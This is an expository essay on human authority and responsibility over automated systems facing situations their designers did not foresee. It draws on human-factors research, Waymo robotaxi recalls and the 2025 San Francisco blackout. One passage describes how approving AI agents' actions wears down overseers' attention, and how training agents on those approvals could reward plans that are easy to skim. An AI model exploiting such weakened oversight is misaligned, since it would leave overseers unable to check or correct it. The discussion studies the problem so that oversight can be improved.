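# Human responsibility and authority over automated systems in anomalous situations

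## When a situation falls outside what an automated system was designed for

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a function without a person performing each step. Such systems run chemical plants, power stations, aircraft and ships, and now also write software. Their designers decide beforehand which conditions they should handle and how. No designer foresees everything, so the companies that use these systems usually keep an operator, a person who supervises the system on site or remotely and takes charge when events go beyond the design.

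In an invented example, a chemical reactor is cooled by water running through a coil inside it, and an automatic controller opens the water valve further whenever the contents warm up. One night the coil cracks. Water leaks into the vessel and reacts with the contents, giving off heat. The controller responds by opening the valve further, which forces more water through the crack. For twenty minutes the temperature barely moves while the valve gradually opens. Then the valve reaches its limit, the temperature climbs and an alarm sounds. The only operator in the control room is responsible, under her job description, for running the reactor safely. But a site rule lets only the shift supervisor cut the cooling to a hot vessel, and the supervisor is at the far end of the site. The questions are who must act, who may act, and who will be held accountable if the vessel bursts.

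The *design rules* of a system are the conditions, limits and responses that its designers provided for. In the example, these are the temperature band, the alarm limit and the instruction to add water when the vessel warms. An *anomalous situation* is a state of the system or its surroundings that the design rules do not cover, or for which they give the wrong response. The cracked coil is anomalous because the rule gives the wrong response. Rarity does not make a situation anomalous. If a pump fails once in ten years, but the designers installed a standby pump that starts automatically, the design rules cover the failure. A situation can be anomalous even when the controller does exactly what the engineers built it to do, as it does in the example.

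*Authority* is both the right and the practical power to decide or carry out an action. An operator who can close a valve but has no right to do so lacks authority, and so does a supervisor who has the right but cannot reach a switch for the next few minutes. *Ability* means having the skill, knowledge, information and time to carry out the action well. *Responsibility* is the duty, before and during an event, to see that a function has a safe outcome. *Liability* means bearing the legal consequences after harm has occurred, and it may fall on someone other than the person who was responsible.

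An authority–responsibility mismatch exists when one party may act and another must answer for the outcome. The invented plant clearly has one. In a sound arrangement, nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The company could quickly give the operator the authority to close the valve by rewriting the site rule. But she might still not close it, because every drill has taught her that a hot reactor needs more cooling. Two papers from 1983 explain why ability is so much harder to provide than authority.

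### Three kinds of work

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) sorts what skilled people do into three kinds. Skill-based work is practised movement done without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle, and people usually can't explain how they do it. Rule-based work follows a stored rule of the form "if this reading, then that action", which the person learned from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. People can report the rule but often haven't put its goal into words. Knowledge-based work begins when no rule fits. The person then has to state the goal, think up possible plans, use their understanding of the system to predict what each would do, and choose one.

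In Rasmussen's terms, the same instrument reading can be a signal, a sign or a symbol. His example is a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. The reading is a signal when an operator holding the flow steady tracks the gap between the needle and the set point. It is a sign when it prompts a stock response. With the valve closed, for example, one needle position is normal and another means that the meter needs recalibrating. If the needle is still in the wrong place after recalibration, the operator has no stock response left and must treat the reading as a symbol, using it to reason about the cause, possibly a leak. Signs cannot be used to make new rules or to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

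Anomalies push people into knowledge-based work almost by definition, since rules come from situations somebody has already met or imagined, although an experienced operator may have a private rule for a fault the designers overlooked. This shift is hard to make under pressure. Rasmussen quotes what operators told Congress about the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. One had taken a high reading on a level gauge to mean too much water in the system, because that was its meaning in the emergency procedure, which was based on a kind of accident the designers had anticipated. Another described the crew trying to settle which of several procedures applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen concluded that people find it difficult to stop searching for a rule that doesn't exist. They can also attend to only a few elements of a problem at once, so they reason in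 chains of simple steps and seldom go back to try another branch.

This is a way of classifying behaviour, supported largely by testimony and recordings of people thinking aloud. One would most like to measure how far over-learned routines interfere when a situation calls for fresh thinking, but Rasmussen conceded that this is very difficult to study, in the laboratory or on paper.

### Bainbridge's ironies

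In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a job spent watching automation does nearly the opposite of preparing someone for the knowledge-based work that anomalies may demand. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of industrial processes. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

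Her argument starts with designers' view that operators are unreliable and should be removed from the system. But designers also make errors, and these are a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, often with little thought given to supporting them, which is one reason function allocation, the deliberate division of work between people and machines, became a subject of its own. Operators are left mostly to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

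Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. The fine timing fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again. When she takes control and the plant starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or her own corrections. She is also taking over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

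Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, which develops through use and feedback on what worked. People recall it well only if they recall it often, and they mostly forget classroom teaching that they don't practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing now and what it will do next, which Bainbridge called working storage. This takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who has been passively monitoring when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time. In the reactor example, she would have to notice within minutes that the valve had been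 creeping open for twenty minutes before the alarm.

Vigilance studies going back to 1950 have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms to detect abnormal conditions, but they may not notice when the alarm system fails. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

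A deeper problem with monitoring is that the company asks the operator to check a computer it installed because the computer does the job better. When engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster, using more variables and more exact criteria than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is a fair description of checking the computer's calculations, but the reactor operator has to decide whether the rule still suits the plant, which she could in principle do without redoing any of them. To do so, she needs to know what the rule assumes, and operators tend to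 lose that sort of knowledge in this job.

Written procedures can't cover every possibility, and companies count on the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. In Rasmussen's terms, this trains them for rule-based work, but an emergency requires knowledge-based work. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

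She thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. She thought people could help when they had several minutes to think. She proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was not possible. Because a simulator cannot present unknown faults, she also recommended training in general strategies. Finally, she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a slow fault can hide it until it can no longer be controlled, as happens with the creeping valve in the invented plant.

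### What later reviews found unresolved

Bainbridge's paper uses other people's findings on skill, memory and attention to draw conclusions about control rooms. It reports no experiment of its own, so its conclusions have to be judged by what happened later. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. A later editorial in the journal *Ergonomics*, *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, highlights two issues from their review, the loss of skill and the difficulty of monitoring sophisticated systems in real time.

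Barry Strauch, a retired investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, examined the argument in light of accidents. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a cruise ship whose captain and his deputy gave the navigation system the wrong setting for the sea conditions, widened its steering limit to quiet the alarms, and handed over to the second mate. When the ship's turns grew sharper, the mate took manual control, as operators learn to do. His corrections made the swings worse until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard. The accident closely resembles the 1983 example of an inexperienced operator whose corrections make a system oscillate.

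When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, the operators in a distant control room thought the alarms indicated a harmless break in the flow inside the pipe. They twice ran the pumps, which was the correct procedure for a break in the flow, but this pushed more oil out through the rupture. The mistake lasted more than 17 hours, and the supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who was out of practice would be no better able to take over.

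Strauch adds another irony, that repeated exposure to an error doesn't necessarily stop people from making it. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, the crews of three airliners relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed on approach and didn't notice that it wasn't holding the speed they had selected, even though the airline industry studies every crash and circulates the findings.

Accidents chosen to fit a theory can't show how often the theory holds, and Strauch acknowledges that air transport has become safer. The United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, but fatal ones had become rare by the time of his review, which he attributes to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation can make a system safer overall and still leave its operator poorly placed to handle a rare emergency. Strauch doubts that anyone will resolve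 the ironies of automation soon. As long as no developer can promise a system free of anomalies, regulators and the public will want a human operator present, and the ironies will remain as long as there is one.

Artificial intelligence has made the operator's job harder. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the problem as a conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to and be able to take over. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no written logic for an operator to study, and further learning can change that behaviour after the operator has got used to it. Even the system's developers may not know the limits of what it can do.

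Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out many steps of a task with little direct human involvement. The agent keeps asking its user for permission, and the user, who is also the overseer, gradually stops reading what she approves. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, approvals from tired users reward plans that are confident and easy to skim, which wear down users' judgement further. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they unfold.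 That seems right, but much of their evidence about agents is early or self-reported, and they present the training loop as a possibility.

The newest restatement is a piece of economics. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors alongside an automated checker, and which decides how much to spend on keeping them in practice. Let *m* be the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* the staff's skill and *G* the checker's precision. Skill lowers *m*, but under the conditions of the model a better checker shrinks what each extra unit of skill achieves:

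∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

When the checker improves, the last bit of practice no longer brings enough benefit to justify it, so the organisation cuts it. In an illustrative example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while its checker works, and the one with the weakest catches 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the first organisation catches 21.5 percent and the second catches 75.0 percent.

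Those figures come from a model. The closest field evidence Gan and Gan cite, an observational study of colonoscopy, fits the pattern but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. The result also depends on people contributing while the checker is working. If they mattered only when it failed, a better checker would not by itself make their skill worth less. The model therefore suits a reviewer of AI-written code better than the reactor operator, whose skills fade simply from lack of use. It adds to Bainbridge's account by showing that skill can be lost without anyone being careless, since the managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it because expected costs fall. Requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during any outage would add about 15 percent to costs for the organisation with the best checker and nothing for the one with the weakest.

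## Finding where the automation's rules stop and judgement begins

Practice and skill help only if someone notices when they are needed. Automation gives little sign of this, because a rule-following machine responds to almost any reading, including one that means something its designers never considered.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, give the standard formal description of such a machine, the finite automaton. It has a set of inputs *W*, a set of outputs *O*, a set of internal states *S*, and two functions that fix what happens next:

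λ: *S* × *W* → *S* (the next state)

δ: *S* × *W* → *O* (the next output)

In the invented reactor, the input is the temperature, the state is the position of the water valve, and the output is a command to open or close it. The purpose of the cooling, to keep the vessel from bursting, is not among the five elements. The engineers had it in mind when they chose δ, but the controller works from δ alone. When leaking water heats the vessel, the controller applies the rule for a warm vessel, the closest one it has. Designers can add an input category for "anything else" that makes the controller stop or call for help, but this is another rule and can also be wrong.

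Something similar happened on a California freeway in the autumn of 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi came up behind police running a rolling road block, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews further on clear debris or an accident. The taxi tried to overtake and drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Overtaking is a reasonable response to most slow vehicles. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan describes meeting a rolling road block for the first time and having no idea what it was. Hogan had no rule for it either, but guessed that officers swerving with their lights on did not want anyone to pass, and so slowed down and stayed behind them.

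### What people add and what it costs

Hogan reinterpreted the situation and changed goals, from making progress to staying out of the way. The reactor operator would have to do the same, switching from trying to cool the vessel to trying to keep water out of it. Rasmussen calls this knowledge-based work, and people do it differently from one another and from one day to the next.

Hollnagel and Dekker defend that variability. They argue that human factors engineering, the discipline that fits people and machines to each other, has treated it as a defect to remove by training, procedures or automation. They distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, from work-as-done. The two always differ because nobody can know working conditions precisely in advance, so people adjust to fill the gap. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring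 patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it, the teams had to go through an elaborate routine of labelling channels, zeroing sensors and opening a particular window before each operation. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. No accident report would mention this work, because it kept things from going wrong.

People also apply the nearest rule, and they can be slow to abandon it. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. The other crew member took between thirty seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. In a real crash on Cape Cod in 1979, a first officer remarked that the approach was too low and got no answer. The captain, who was also the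 airline's president and had just hired the first officer, hardly ever answered and often flew low, but this time he was incapacitated and may have been dead. No automation was involved. The first officer had a familiar explanation for the silence and kept to it, much as the pipeline controllers in Michigan kept to theirs.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue from cases and do not count how often people's adjustments rescue or harm a system, which would be hard to do because most rescues go unrecorded. They accept that variability needs limits, but object to setting them by enforcing compliance without first finding out why people work as they do. This position is more modest than calling variability "indispensable", and easier to accept.

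Self-driving cars raise the trade-off in a new form. Rivers reports Waymo's own figure that its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95 percent below that of human drivers. If that figure is roughly right, consistency is much safer than variability in ordinary driving. But cars that all run the same program also make the same mistakes. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a report it had to file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Seven human drivers might also have made mistakes there, but they would not all have been following the same instructions.

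### Ways of leaving the design rules

When a self-driving car cannot continue, regulations require it to bring itself to a *safe stop*, a stable, low-risk state that road engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compiled nearly thirty reasons for such stops and sorted them into groups. One group covers failures and disturbances within the conditions the car was built for, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or flash ice. Another covers the edge of those conditions, such as when the car is about to leave its permitted area and no driver takes over. Both groups were already in the engineering literature.

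Kröger and Brettin added a group for the "unexpected, unconsidered by design". It contains:

- temporary requirements imposed from outside
- hazards that designers could have foreseen but did not consider
- hazards they did consider, at values beyond those they assumed
- combinations of events that nobody imagined, or that designers dismissed as too unlikely
- conditions that have changed since the last update
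- misbehaviour by the people in the car

Kröger and Brettin do not claim that the list is complete. It has a more serious limitation as a catalogue of anomalies, because a car stops for a reason only if its software has registered that something is wrong. When they traced the consequences of five of the reasons with a small group of experts, they found cases in which the car would have driven on, outside the traffic rules or the conditions it was designed for. They ask whether someone outside the car therefore has to monitor it continuously. Waymo's recall reports are also largely about cars that drove on.

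An automated system can respond wrongly when a condition its designers foresaw is more severe than they assumed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this as a general fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. The software detected the hazard, but its response suited a milder one, such as a wet road or a shallow puddle.

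An automated system can also apply a sound rule to a false reading of the situation. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts an example from the recall filing. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo taxi stopped when one of them signalled it to. Then passing traffic hid the officer, the way looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. It is a good rule to go when the way is clear and nobody is holding the car back, but the officer was still holding this one back. One could equally class the fault as a missing rule, that an officer's order stands until the officer lifts it. The categories overlap, and an investigator trying to fix the fault will usually have to try more than one.

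Rules can also conflict. Waymo programmed its cars to stay put for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and also to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the conflict to August 2025, when the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the flashing lights. Police and local authorities issued 12 citations in under two months, though nobody was hit. Neither rule had changed, and someone reviewing them for consistency might have found no problem, because the conflict depended on a prediction made elsewhere in the program. A person would resolve it by remembering that children may be crossing. Waymo's remedy was to rank one rule above the other,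 which may not have been enough. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into further violations, most of which happened after the company had announced the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Cases that nobody imagined are the hardest to document, because outsiders rarely know what the designers discussed. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports a likely example from July 2026. Holiday traffic stood still for so long that the batteries of idling Waymo taxis ran flat, and the dead cars blocked the streets for hours. Traffic jams and flat batteries are both ordinary, but the designers seem not to have planned for a jam long enough to drain many batteries at once, with each dead car then lengthening the jam.

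### The San Francisco power cut

A better-documented case of ordinary events combining badly occurred in the same city seven months earlier. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its cars treat them as four-way stops, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns.

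In some cases, the software also sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it first put cars on the road, and that they had worked during smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

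Waymo (2026) gave a fuller chronology to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and the staff fell behind. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back.

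Simple arithmetic shows why a help desk that copes for hours can fail quickly. Suppose *n* staff each need *t* minutes to answer a request, so that together they handle *n*/*t* a minute. If *a* requests arrive each minute, then for as long as *a* is larger than *n*/*t*, the queue grows by

*a* − *n*/*t* requests a minute.

In an invented example, ten staff who each need half a minute per request can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes, probably in a traffic jam.

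Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals in its account of a March 2026 hearing held by city supervisors. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

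Waymo's design covered each part of this situation, with a rule for dark traffic lights, a rule for uncertainty and people to answer the cars' requests. It failed because it relied on those requests arriving more or less independently, and a power cut triggers many at once. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors that the scale of the blackout, together with the system's caution at dark intersections, had posed a unique challenge, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

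In the terms used for the reactor, Waymo had withheld the authority to proceed from its cars and given it to people who then lacked the time to use it. The company has since set up an internal alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff now sort operational problems by priority. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This marking addresses the underlying fault, because it gives every car information about the blackout that none could establish from one intersection. However, if the checks ever caught real errors, reducing their number will let more errors through, and Waymo has not published how often they caught one.

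Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. That is hard to accept after the ambulance delay. In an interview for Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wanted a requirement for backup remote staff. Outsiders cannot easily assess either proposal because Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, and without that figure nobody else can estimate how large a surge would overwhelm the staff.

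### Recognising the unfamiliar

An automated car needs some sign that a situation is unusual before it can request help or make a safe stop. Programs that learn from examples have no built-in way to recognize this. A simple program scores how well a scene fits each category it has learned and picks the best match. Engineers can set the car to slow, stop or request help when the best score falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more strange scenes but also interrupts more ordinary journeys. No threshold helps when a strange scene scores well because it looks like something familiar.

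Waymo's results on the road in 2025 and 2026 were uneven. The cars recognised most dark traffic lights, and in April the software recognised the flood water. They handled freeway construction much worse. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, because the software had not recognised the signs. Seven cars drove between cones in May, and Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. These two causes need different repairs, and an update that reached the whole fleet by the end of June changed both how the software recognises construction zones and how it ranks hazards.

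Eleven more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country. Rivers reported at the end of November that the company was still working on a remedy. The recall reports count failures without stating how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, so they cannot give a detection rate. They do show that a repair prompted by one set of closures did not prevent trouble at later ones. Road works are a familiar kind of hazard, but the cars met them in arrangements that the software had not learned to recognise.

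Waymo's remedies suggest that it does not fully trust the car to detect anomalies alone. For floods, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads where water was likely. For planned construction, it improved the advance identification of the zones, and for power cuts, it marks the affected region. In each case, the car relies on outside information to identify where its rules stop. This is sensible when somebody already has the information, as a highway agency does about its own road works, but it doesn't help when nobody does, as when a coil cracks at night. Kröger and Brettin recommend simulating rarer events during design, but they expect some uncertainty to remain whatever the engineers do.

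### How compensation hides an approaching limit

An operator may not notice that automation is nearing its limit because it is still compensating for the problem. In 1985, the outer right engine of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the aircraft from turning to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Norman writes that by the time the crew could see anything was wrong, they had no time to work out the cause.

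The mechanism is the same as in the reactor. Let *d* be the disturbance and *u* the correction, which cannot exceed some maximum *u*ₘₐₓ. What the operator sees is the remaining error, *e* = *d* − *u*. As long as *d* is below the maximum, a good controller keeps *u* equal to *d*:

*e* = 0 while *d* ≤ *u*ₘₐₓ

*e* = *d* − *u*ₘₐₓ once *d* > *u*ₘₐₓ

The displayed error stays at zero however fast the disturbance grows, and starts to climb only when the controller can no longer compensate. Until then, the only warning is in *u*. Suppose the reactor's valve normally stands 40 percent open and, after the coil cracks, opens by three percentage points a minute. It reaches its limit after twenty minutes, and a temperature alarm sounds only after that. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 15 points more open than usual would sound after five minutes, leaving fifteen minutes to find the leak before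 the valve reaches its limit.

In 1987, an airline crew was luckier than the one on Flight 006. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level was falling in a tank that should not have been feeding any engine. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. A large fuel leak had made one wing heavier than the other, and the autopilot was holding the heavier wing up. When the first officer switched the autopilot off, the aircraft began to roll.

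Norman based his argument on a thought experiment about these two flights, in which the captain hands control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would make the same corrections but would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". For the captain, both arrangements are a kind of automation, but only the first officer would comment on the corrections. Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback. Autopilots had become capable enough to take over the work but not to report on it as a colleague would, so he wanted designers to make them either more intelligent or less.

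The first officer in this thought experiment is somewhat idealized. The first officer on the Cape Cod flight remarked on the low approach, and it made no difference. Norman fairly uses that crash to show that feedback can fail without automation, but it also shows that a human colleague does not guarantee effective feedback. On the two autopilot flights, the information was, strictly speaking, available, because both autopilots turned the wheel in front of the pilots, but nobody paid attention to it in time. More alarms would not necessarily help, because a cockpit full of separate buzzers, each with its own fixed limit, confuses people. Norman wanted continual, natural feedback and admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it.

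Six years earlier, Bainbridge had made the simpler request that automatic controls also watch for unusual changes in the variables they control. She also wanted them to "fail obviously", which went against graceful degradation, a quality engineers admire, in which performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Comparisons of people and machines traditionally listed graceful degradation as a human advantage, but she advised against copying it in computers because a gradual decline is hard for a monitor to detect. Kröger and Brettin recommend it for cars, along with continuous self-monitoring that reports anomalies. The two positions are compatible if the machine announces each step of the decline. An aircraft has to keep flying with whatever still works, so these announcements are the part of failing obviously that its crew can use.

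### Rules that come with reasons

Rules and judgement are less sharply separated in AI agents built on language models, because a developer can give such a system the reason for a rule as well as the rule. *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, discusses when to use rules and when to rely on judgement. Rules are predictable and open to inspection, and violations are easy to identify. They do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that their writers did not anticipate, and following the rules rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new situations, but it is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

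Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, partly because it considers Claude capable enough to be trusted like an experienced professional, without a rigid checklist. It also thinks that unexplained rules generalise badly in training. For example, a model might be trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not serve the person. The model might then learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and carry this into unrelated situations. Anthropic offers this as its present understanding. If it is right, a bad rule may make a language model worse at other things too, whereas a bad rule in a thermostat affects only temperature.

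Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets firm rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes actions, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It says firm rules make most sense where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Claude is supposed to follow these constraints even if it becomes convinced that ethics requires otherwise. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, however confident it is in its reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it mistaken views or harmful values. When it announced the document, Anthropic added that firm rules make a model's behaviour easier to test.

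This is what Anthropic intends, and the company acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way. A written purpose also helps only when the system recognises that a case has departed from it. A language model controlling the reactor, given the aim of keeping the vessel intact, might work out that the water was now producing the heat. It might also miss this, or reach an equally plausible but wrong conclusion, and the plant's engineers would find it hard to predict which. If they had considered a cracked coil, they could have known exactly how the simple controller would respond.

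The reactor example also suggests that a firm prohibition is safest where doing nothing is safe, a condition that Anthropic's reasons for firm rules leave out. The site rule that only the shift supervisor may cut the cooling to a hot vessel seems to fit those reasons well, since a wrong decision could be disastrous and a junior operator's judgement may be poor. Yet on the night of the leak, obeying the rule endangers the plant, because water keeps running into the vessel while the operator waits. By contrast, a model can always obey a ban on helping with a bioweapon by declining, which does little harm. Before writing a firm prohibition, designers should check that doing nothing is safe, just as they should check that a car told to stop when in doubt has somewhere safe to stop.

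## Dividing the work and writing down who is responsible

The reactor's site rule and its operator's job description are each reasonable on their own. They conflict only when a problem such as a leaking coil occurs, and whoever wrote one may never have read the other. Designers can find such conflicts beforehand if they treat function allocation as a single task and record all of it in one place.

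### The procedure

1. State the system goals, meaning what the system is for and what it has to keep safe. For the reactor, these are making the product and keeping the vessel intact. "Add water when the vessel warms" does not belong here, because it is only the usual way of reaching the second goal.
2. List the functions that serve those goals, including work that nobody does on an ordinary day, such as noticing a leak in the coil.
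3. Assign every function to people, automation or both. Do this for normal running, then again for each abnormal condition the designers can think of, and once more for conditions they can't.
4. For every entry, name who may act and who answers for the outcome. The name should be a post that somebody fills on every shift. "Operations" names nobody.
5. Check for functions that nobody holds, for functions where one party acts and another answers, and for posts whose holders would lack the skill, information or time to do what the table gives them.

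When designers find a gap at the last step, they usually go back to an earlier one. Researchers have argued mostly about the third step.

### Ways of assigning functions

In 1951 a group of psychologists led by Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. They listed people as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly, repeating a routine, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer using the list gives each function to whichever is listed as better at it. This is easy to do and still makes a useful first draft, but the list becomes outdated as machines improve. For example, machines now do a great deal of pattern recognition.

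The list also leaves out the connections between functions, which prevent designers from reassigning them one at a time. Johnson explains in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on airliner cockpits, that taking a function away from a pilot may save little work, because the pilot still has to do some of the same actions for another function. It may also create work, since the pilot may now have to look for information that they used to pick up while performing the function.

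A second method is to automate whatever engineers can and leave the rest to people. Few designers would defend it as a theory, but it spares them from deciding what the human job should be. Bainbridge objected that the leftover tasks form an arbitrary collection. They also change whenever engineers automate something else, so the operator's job can become considerably different without anyone redesigning it.

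Levels of automation are meant to describe the range between manual and automatic control. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-step scale in 1978. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. In between, the computer may suggest an action, carry it out if the person approves, or carry it out unless the person objects in time. These distinctions are useful, but a single number can't show that a system gathers information automatically while leaving the decision to a person.

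*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gives the objection some support. It reports a survey of 289 users of AI agents in the United States about everyday and work tasks. Respondents distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how much they wanted to work on it with the AI, how much the AI should lead, and where humans should keep authority. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show that a design with four separate settings would be safer than one with a single scale.

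Missy Cummings, the former road-safety adviser who wanted backup remote staff for robotaxis, has proposed matching automation to uncertainty. She adds a fourth kind of work, expertise, to Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge. In her scheme, automation suits skill-based work and well-understood rules, where uncertainty is low, and people should keep more of the work as uncertainty rises. Of the four methods, this one addresses anomalies most directly. Its weakness is that uncertainty depends on the situation as much as on the function. Cooling a vessel is among the most predictable jobs in a plant, but it becomes unpredictable when the coil cracks. The method also leaves people with the rare and difficult work that Bainbridge argues they will be out of practice at, so a company that adopts it has to pay for practice.

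All four methods deal with who should do the work. None of them settles who answers for it.

### The double bind

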